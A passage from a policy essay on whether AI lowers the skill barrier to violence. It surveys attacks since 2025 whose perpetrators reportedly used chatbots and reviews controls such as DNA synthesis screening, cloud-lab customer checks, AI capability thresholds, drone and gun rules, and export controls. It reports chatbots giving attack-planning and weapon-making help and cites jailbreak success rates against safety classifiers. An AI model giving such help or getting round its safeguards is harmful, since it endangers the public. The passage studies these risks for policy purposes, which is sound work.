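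Partly trained people and organised groups probably gain most from today's AI, because they already have more of what an attack requires than untrained people do. Untrained individuals would gain most if machines took over nearly every stage.

### What training brings besides skill

Learning a trade takes years, usually spent among other people. A student in a laboratory has supervisors, colleagues who see what she orders and what she leaves in the freezer, and rules she can lose her job for breaking. On this argument, the time spent training was a barrier to attack in addition to the skill itself, because it gave other people a chance to notice someone dangerous and gave the student a chance to change her mind. A machine that supplied the skill without the apprenticeship would remove both chances.

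How well workplaces do this is uncertain. *Unmet Expectations*, an article based on a survey of life scientists at a large research institution, says official guidance asks them for a "culture of responsibility" in which they watch for risks and follow rules without supervision. *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* describes a Swiss project that brought together people from more than 30 academic institutes. Only one institute reportedly had specific guidelines on responsible behaviour, though participants said their strict safety rules also covered much of security. One participant had been involved in a case of suspected deliberate misuse, and another had turned down a foreign collaboration because of the risk.

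Such low numbers could mean that training screens people well or that hardly anyone is dangerous. The 2001 anthrax letters, the one large incident the Swiss participants cited, complicate the argument because the FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army laboratory sent them, though he died before any trial. Colleagues and rules are therefore at best a partial restraint, but people who teach themselves lack even that, and the company running a chatbot is only a weak substitute for a supervisor.

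### Dynamite and the Kalashnikov

New technology has helped violence spread before, often without any rise in skill. The security scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin examines two centuries of this history in *Power to the People* (2020). She distinguishes closed innovation, where states control access to a technology, as with nuclear weapons, from open innovation, where anyone can buy a technology, use it and find new purposes for it. She argues that violent groups rarely adopt the most advanced weapons and instead take up things that are cheap, simple, widely available and useful in many settings.

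Dynamite is her main example. Alfred Nobel meant it for engineering, and strong industrial demand made governments slow to restrict it. *Terror and Technology From Dynamite to Drones* (Hammes, 2020) reports her finding that the vast majority of 1,291 recorded bombings took place within 150 miles of a high-explosives factory. That suggests access mattered a great deal, although factories, cities and anarchists also tended to be in the same industrial regions. Hammes adds that successful bombings drew more people to anarchism, which led to more bombings. In the formula's terms, N grew because s was high, so treating the three terms as independent may understate the effect of a few successes.

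The Soviet Union kept the Kalashnikov rifle from its allies for years. The rifle became widespread after Soviet leaders began to trade it and other countries built factories to make it. Rebels won about 35% of their wars between 1900 and 1949 and 55% after 1950. Cronin rightly doesn't credit the rifle alone for this increase, since colonial empires were collapsing and the superpowers were arming rebels in the same decades.

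Three scholars reviewed the book in *Roundtable XII-14* (Law, Avant and colleagues, 2021). Deborah Avant asked why Cronin had picked these two weapons. Cronin replied that she had chosen them for their outsized impact, and had also studied why other explosives and firearms didn't catch on. That answers part of the objection, but a list of traits drawn from two famous successes will always fit those two well. Jennifer Spindel pointed out that Nobel collected no information about who used dynamite, whereas the maker of a modern drone may receive its location every time it flies. A chatbot's owner can likewise see what people ask, which makes AI a less open technology than dynamite unless users run it on their own computers.

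### Attacks since 2025 in which the attacker used AI

A serving US special forces soldier blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel on 1 January 2025. Police said he had used ChatGPT to look for information and help plan the attack. Federal investigators said the man who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs that May had used an AI chat program for research. Prosecutors said a suspect in the Palisades fire in California had asked ChatGPT to make images of burning cities and had asked it a legal question.

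In other cases the claim comes from journalists or researchers. DW reports that a 16-year-old who stabbed classmates in Pirkkala, Finland, wrote his manifesto with ChatGPT's help. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) relays a finding by Tech Against Terrorism, a monitoring organisation, that the cell behind the November 2025 explosion in New Delhi had used ChatGPT for research. The magazine Mother Jones investigated the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT after a school shooting killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026. *OpenAI Tried to Hide ChatGPT Giving Extremely Specific Advice* (Dupré, 2026) summarises months of talk about mass violence, and *ChatGPT Helped “Sadistic” School Shooter Build 3D-Printed Weapons* (Armed with Reason, 2026) says the chatbot also helped with making guns. *17-Year-Old Used ChatGPT to Plot Family Massacre in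 Massachusetts* (Charles, 2026) reports on a teenager whom police arrested that August.

| Attack | Whose account | What AI is said to have supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas, January 2025 | Police | Information and planning help |
| Palisades fire, January 2025 | Prosecutors, about a suspect | Information on a legal question, and images |
| Palm Springs, May 2025 | Federal investigators | Information |
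| Pirkkala, May 2025 | News report | Help with writing |
| New Delhi, November 2025 | Monitoring organisation | Information |
| Tumbler Ridge, February 2026 | Journalists | Planning help and help making weapons |
| Massachusetts, August 2026 | News report, about a suspect | Planning help |

AI did not supply a skill in any of the three official accounts, and the Las Vegas attacker was already a highly trained soldier. The Tumbler Ridge case comes closest, because help with making a weapon is coaching. But the published conversations can't show whether the attacker would have managed with only the designs and advice that amateurs were already finding online. Officials have focused instead on OpenAI's failure to report her. The company had blocked her account eight months earlier without telling the police, according to Novinky.cz's *S plánováním útoků pomáhala AI. Potvrzeno přes 70 mrtvých*,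 and British Columbia announced that it would sue the company over this.

Counts of such cases are rising. *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*, published in October 2026 by ICCT, a research centre in The Hague, identified at least eleven extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI. In November, Novinky.cz reported that Tech Against Terrorism's wider count was more than 30 violent acts and more than 70 deaths. That count includes deaths in any case where somebody used AI, whether or not AI caused them. As chatbots become a normal way to look things up, more attackers will use them, as happened with search engines, even if chatbots help nobody to attack.

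Some of the plots also had little substance. Broekaert and Clarke describe an 18-year-old arrested in Vienna in April 2025. Investigators found violent fantasies and questions about explosives in his ChatGPT history, but no imminent plot. He may have counted toward the formula's N without being able to try. Broekaert and Clarke also caution that many foiled plots never become public.

Tests show that help is available from chatbots. Tech Against Terrorism sent more than 2,300 requests based on real terrorist uses to 27 AI models and judged 32% of the answers usable, according to DW. *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* (Meyer, 2026) reported in November 2026 that US federal investigators posing as ordinary users had obtained planning help from four leading chatbots. Neither test could measure whether the help works, because nobody carried out the plans.

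The specialists DW interviewed disagree about the consequences. Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, expects many more attacks that involve AI in some way, but doesn't think AI alone will make them succeed more often. Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, accepts that a determined person can find most of the information elsewhere, but worries that a chatbot can coach people, which a manual can't, and that those who lacked the time or ability can now get much further. The official accounts so far fit Dass's view, though the Tumbler Ridge reports fit Hadley's better. Deciding between them would require comparing attackers who used AI with similar people who didn't, and nobody appears to have done that.

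## Which controls do not depend on skill being scarce?

The scarcity of skill was an unplanned safeguard. Governments can't strengthen it, and engineers may unintentionally weaken it by building more capable robots or chatbots that teach better.

Other controls act on materials, machines, services, AI models or people. One test of these controls is whether they would still work if everybody had the skill. A person who knows how to build a virus from its genetic sequence still needs the DNA, so a check on DNA orders passes. Safeguards that stop a chatbot from coaching beginners fail, because they work by keeping skill scarce. This affects how long they are likely to be useful, but it isn't a reason to drop them.

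### Screening orders for DNA

Biologists routinely order DNA from companies that build it to a given sequence. Screening an order means comparing the sequence with those of dangerous organisms and toxins, and checking who is ordering.

A White House policy issued on 5 November 2026 requires anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from approved suppliers. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, these suppliers must screen orders with software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, confirm who their customers are, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. Laboratory machines that print DNA must refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal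 funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against her whole institution.

The main change is in who does the checking. The CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that the earlier American framework relied mainly on suppliers vouching for themselves. Some duties apply whoever is paying. According to *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry*, American law already forbids suppliers to provide certain regulated sequences to people without authorisation, so they have to screen for at least those.

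Other governments are at different stages:

| Place | Measure | Whom it binds | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Funding policy | Recipients of federal life sciences money, and suppliers who want to sell to them | Issued November 2026, in full force from October 2027 |
| United States | Senate and House bills | Private companies too | Before Congress |
| European Union | Biotech Act | Sellers of listed sequences and DNA printers | Proposed December 2025, adoption expected in 2027 |
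| United Kingdom | Guidance | Nobody, as it is voluntary | Published October 2024 |
| New Zealand | Gene Technology Bill | Private companies | Stalled over its provisions on genetic modification |

In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Mehta and Hopkins (2026) estimate that American buyers account for 30–40% of the world's purchases of synthetic DNA, so foreign suppliers have a commercial reason to meet American rules. A U.S. Senate bill, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, would have the Secretary of Commerce write binding regulations. The European Commission's *European Biotech Act* (2025) would require more than sequence checks. According to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, sellers would have to establish that a customer has a legitimate need, suitable credentials and proper facilities, and refuse and report anything suspicious.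 Mehta and Hopkins, who are also the source for the dates and status of the foreign measures, put the maximum penalty at 5% of a company's annual worldwide revenue.

There is little direct evidence that screening prevents attacks, partly because biological attacks are so rare that nobody could detect a fall in their number. RAND Europe's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026) is the fullest attempt to weigh costs against benefits. Its model estimates net benefits of €193 million a year from voluntary guidance, €1.1 billion from a rule tied to research funding and €4.6 billion from a mandatory rule, which would return €6 for every €1 spent.

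These figures imply that a mandatory rule would cost roughly €0.9 billion a year and prevent losses of about €5.5 billion. If the costs are right, the policy would break even if its benefits were overestimated almost sixfold. That margin would be comfortable for an ordinary regulation, but perhaps not for this one, because its benefits depend on the yearly chance of a disaster that past data can't reliably estimate. The ranking of the three options is more believable than the totals, since it mostly depends on how much of the market each would cover. Sentinel Bio, which funds work on preventing pandemics, helped pay for the research.

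The check is cheap for legitimate users. RAND Europe assumed €100 for each flagged order, and some companies put the cost of checking a customer nearer $20. The checks do more harm when they lead people to delay, change or abandon research. Small companies also bear more of the burden than large ones. *Closing the implementation gap* argues that one set of European rules would spare them the expense of meeting different national thresholds, while Mehta and Hopkins warn that regulation can entrench big suppliers who find compliance easy.

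Industry support for mandatory screening of DNA synthesis orders is unusually strong. The Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes a June 2026 open letter in which the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined leaders of American DNA manufacturers in asking Congress for such a requirement. Although the signatories have something to gain, industries seldom ask for rules that cost them money. Manufacturers who already screen would like their competitors to pay for it too, and AI companies benefit from any safeguard that doesn't depend on their models.

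### Knowing the customer of a cloud lab

A cloud lab runs customers' experiments on its own machines, so its operator is well placed to check those experiments. No country seems to have passed a law specifically about these checks. Operators must follow the ordinary rules on biosafety and exports, and anything further is voluntary. SIPRI found that awareness of the risks varies significantly among cloud labs and similar new businesses, and recommends that they combine export-control compliance with biosafety, biosecurity and research security measures.

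The European test for DNA customers would need changes to suit a cloud lab. A DNA seller can ask whether a customer has a suitable laboratory, but a cloud lab's customers use the operator's laboratory. The operator would therefore have to check who the customer is, what the work is for and whether the experiment matches that purpose.

Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know Your Scientist*, propose a three-tier system of customer checks for AI tools that design proteins, based on the rules that make banks check customers for money laundering. They think such checks suit biology better than filters on what a tool will answer, because nobody can yet reliably predict what a new biological sequence will do.

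By 2011 banks had been required to check their customers for decades, yet the UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that year that authorities seized or froze well under 1% of the criminal money laundered through the financial system. That figure leaves out the criminals whom the checks deterred, though, and a cloud lab has far fewer customers than a bank and sees exactly what each one wants done. No cloud lab operator appears to publish how many customers it turns away, so outsiders can't tell how well its checks work. The checks also make legitimate users wait longer and disclose research they might prefer to keep confidential. This burden is probably heaviest for people at start-ups and others without a well-known institution to vouch for them.

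### What AI companies promise to do at a threshold

The largest AI companies have each described levels of biological and chemical capability at which they will add safeguards. A model reaches the lower of Anthropic's two levels if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make a known weapon. The higher level concerns new weapons. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) treats that model as having reached the lower level. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) similarly distinguishes helping novices make known threats from helping experts develop new ones.

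When a company decides a model has reached the lower threshold, it monitors conversations, blocks dangerous answers and protects the model against theft. Anthropic first did this in May 2025, when it couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached that threshold.

The companies wrote these commitments themselves, but some governments have begun to give them legal force. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires the biggest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. The law lets the companies choose their own thresholds. The Belfer Center considers the American system too dependent on voluntary restraint and proposes that licensed private auditors enforce safety outcomes that the government defines.

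Companies have published reasonably good evidence that the filters block most of what they are meant to block. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, reports a test of 10,000 prompts written to get past a model's safeguards, of which 86% succeeded without the filters and 4.4% with them. The filters increased refusals of ordinary users' requests by 0.38 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance, but raised the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7%. Anthropic reported in January 2026 that a later version needed far less computing power and refused about one ordinary request in 2,000.

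An average over all users hides how unevenly these filters affect people. Someone asking for recipes or spreadsheet help will almost never trigger them, but a virologist may do so often. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, suggests giving trusted users access first, with extra authorisation, logging and human review for riskier work. It also says that monitoring designed for chatbots won't be enough for AI agents, because the warning signs may be spread over many small actions instead of appearing in one question.

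Filters that block a model's answers matter only to the extent that those answers would have helped someone. The only large laboratory trial, which used unfiltered models from 2025, could neither find nor rule out a moderate benefit to beginners. Depending on how much current models help, the filters could prevent a great deal of harm, or prevent little while burdening mainly biologists.

### Drones, home-made guns and printers

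Drone rules rely instead on the idea that people behave better if others can find out who they are. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires owners to register most drones, for $5 every three years. Its Remote ID rule, fully enforced since March 2024, requires registered drones to broadcast an identifying number, their own position and that of their controller or take-off point. EU Implementing Regulation 2019/947 has required a similar broadcast from many drones since January 2024. Britain extended its registration and online test to lighter drones in January 2026.

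The registration and broadcast rules bind civilian owners and pilots, and cost most of them little beyond the fee and, for an older aircraft, a broadcast module. Some hobbyists object that strangers can see where they are standing. There is limited evidence that the rules help. The system was still at an early stage in June 2024, when the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, recommended that the FAA do more to help local police use the broadcasts in investigations. Registration is probably most useful against careless pilots, since it helps police identify the owner after an incident. It can deter only attackers who mind being identified, and some expect to die or be arrested.

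Gun laws try to regulate the maker before anybody uses the weapon. In 2022 the ATF adopted a rule that treats some kits of gun parts as firearms, so their sellers must have a licence, put serial numbers on the parts and run background checks on buyers. The Supreme Court upheld the rule in March 2025, in *Bondi v. VanDerStok*, a month after President Trump ordered a review of recent firearms rules. Experts and beginners face the same background check, so the rule doesn't depend on the buyer's skill.

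In 2023, the first full year of the rule, police recovered 27,490 suspected home-made guns, 43% more than in 2021. The increase doesn't show that the rule failed, because police were still learning to report such guns and people may have made many of them before the rule took effect. A better test would track guns by date of manufacture, but that date is seldom possible to establish for a gun without a serial number.

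Other laws concern the machine or the design file. California has required a state manufacturer's licence since 2023 for anyone who makes a gun with a 3D printer. New South Wales made it an offence in 2015 to possess digital plans for making a gun. In January 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, proposed that 3D printers sold in the state include technology to block gun production. This last approach would burden the most people, because every printer owner would pay for the software and put up with its mistakes, though very few will ever try to make a gun. Nobody seems to have published a trial of how often such software blocks harmless print jobs, which legislators would need to know to judge the proposal.

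### Controls that governments apply to one another

Export controls require a company to get a licence before it sends listed goods or technology abroad. The lists include laboratory equipment, chemicals and precision machine tools, and many countries also require a licence for unlisted goods if the exporter knows the buyer wants them for weapons of mass destruction. The Australia Group, an informal arrangement of more than 40 participants, agrees common lists for chemical and biological goods, which its members enforce through their own laws, such as EU Regulation 2021/821. UN Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004) obliges every state to keep such controls and to stop non-state groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

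The best-known success came in October 2003, when authorities diverted a ship carrying parts from A. Q. Khan's network for Libya's uranium enrichment programme. Libya gave up its unconventional weapons programmes two months later. The interception may have hurried the decision, but Libya had already been negotiating in secret with Britain and the United States since the spring. Authorities also intercepted purchases by Iraq, where export controls seem to have slowed the programme without being the only obstacle. Export controls are generally better at delaying a state than at stopping it, and the delay gives others time to act.

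Export licensing creates paperwork and delays for exporters. An American executive order from 1995 gives agencies up to 90 days to settle a licence application or refer it to the president, while a competitor abroad may be able to ship within a week. Scientists may also need licences to share technical information with foreign colleagues, though published research is generally exempt.

Talks on autonomous weapons have not produced comparable rules, and no treaty specifically on these weapons is in force. Since 2017 a group of government experts has met in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. In 2023 the parties asked the group to draft elements of an agreement and report to their review conference in November 2026. Many governments favour banning autonomous weapons that cannot be used in line with the laws of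 war and regulating the rest, for instance by requiring human judgement over targets. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, for further consultations in New York, and Russia voted against. The Geneva group decides by consensus, so a large majority isn't enough there.

Such a treaty would bind states, so it would affect armed groups only indirectly. It might do so by limiting which weapons armies buy, store and pass to allies. The closest precedent is the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which states agreed before any army had used the lasers widely. No army has since made them a normal weapon, but perhaps few wanted to. Ukraine and Russia, by contrast, are already automating drones because they are short of soldiers and each jams the other's drone signals, so a strict rule would put them at a military disadvantage.

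### What to regulate first

People who want safeguards on AI models now, before any trial has found a large uplift, argue mainly from timing. Companies release models faster than anyone can run a trial like Active Site's, so by the time a trial showed that a model was dangerous, people would have been using it for months. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* similarly says that AI abilities to design new organisms are well beyond current systems but "may be closer than they seem", and urges Congress to strengthen biosecurity before they arrive. Brent and McKelvey's argument that people overrate tacit knowledge also supports acting early.

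Ben Ouagrham-Gormley prefers export controls, inspections and the disruption of weapons programmes to early regulation of the technology, because she reads the history as showing that know-how belongs to teams and organisations. If she is right, an inspection that forces a programme to move, or the arrest of a few key people, destroys know-how that a chatbot can't replace. Restricting a chatbot removes information that was never enough on its own, and hinders the scientists who develop vaccines and treatments.

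The two sides mostly have different attackers in mind. Export controls and inspections suit states and large groups, which have factories, supply chains or teams that inspectors can find. A lone attacker has much less to inspect. Safeguards on AI models are aimed at lone attackers and do little about a state, which can train its own model or hire specialists. Her priorities therefore make sense for most past cases, but they are weakest for lone attackers, the case AI is most likely to change.

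Governments that regulate models too early cause researchers to lose time and some useful work, but a later government can relax the rules, whereas nobody can add safeguards to a model that people have already downloaded if governments wait too long. This is a good reason to decide about downloadable models before release. It is a weaker reason to require strict filters on every hosted model, since a company can tighten its filters within days.

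DNA screening is less contentious because it fits both views. Like an export control, it acts on a material, and its value doesn't depend on how much AI helps beginners. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, experts estimated that mandatory screening, together with safeguards on AI models, would cut the yearly epidemic risk they expected after the AI milestones from 1.5% to 0.4%. These estimates are informed opinion, and specialists in the later survey badly misjudged how beginners would do in the lab. But specialists may well be better at judging the effect of a check on materials, which they deal with every day, than the abilities of people they seldom meet.

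Some of the money could also go to limiting the damage from attacks that prevention fails to stop. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) has separate chapters on prevention, detection, attribution and response. The Belfer Center recommends monitoring wastewater and air for new diseases and keeping vaccine factories ready. These measures work whatever the attacker's skill, and they help with natural outbreaks, which are much more common. They cost public money but put no new conditions on researchers, hobbyists or companies, which makes them easier to justify while the size of the threat is uncertain. They do not help against gun or drone attacks, where the harm is over within minutes.
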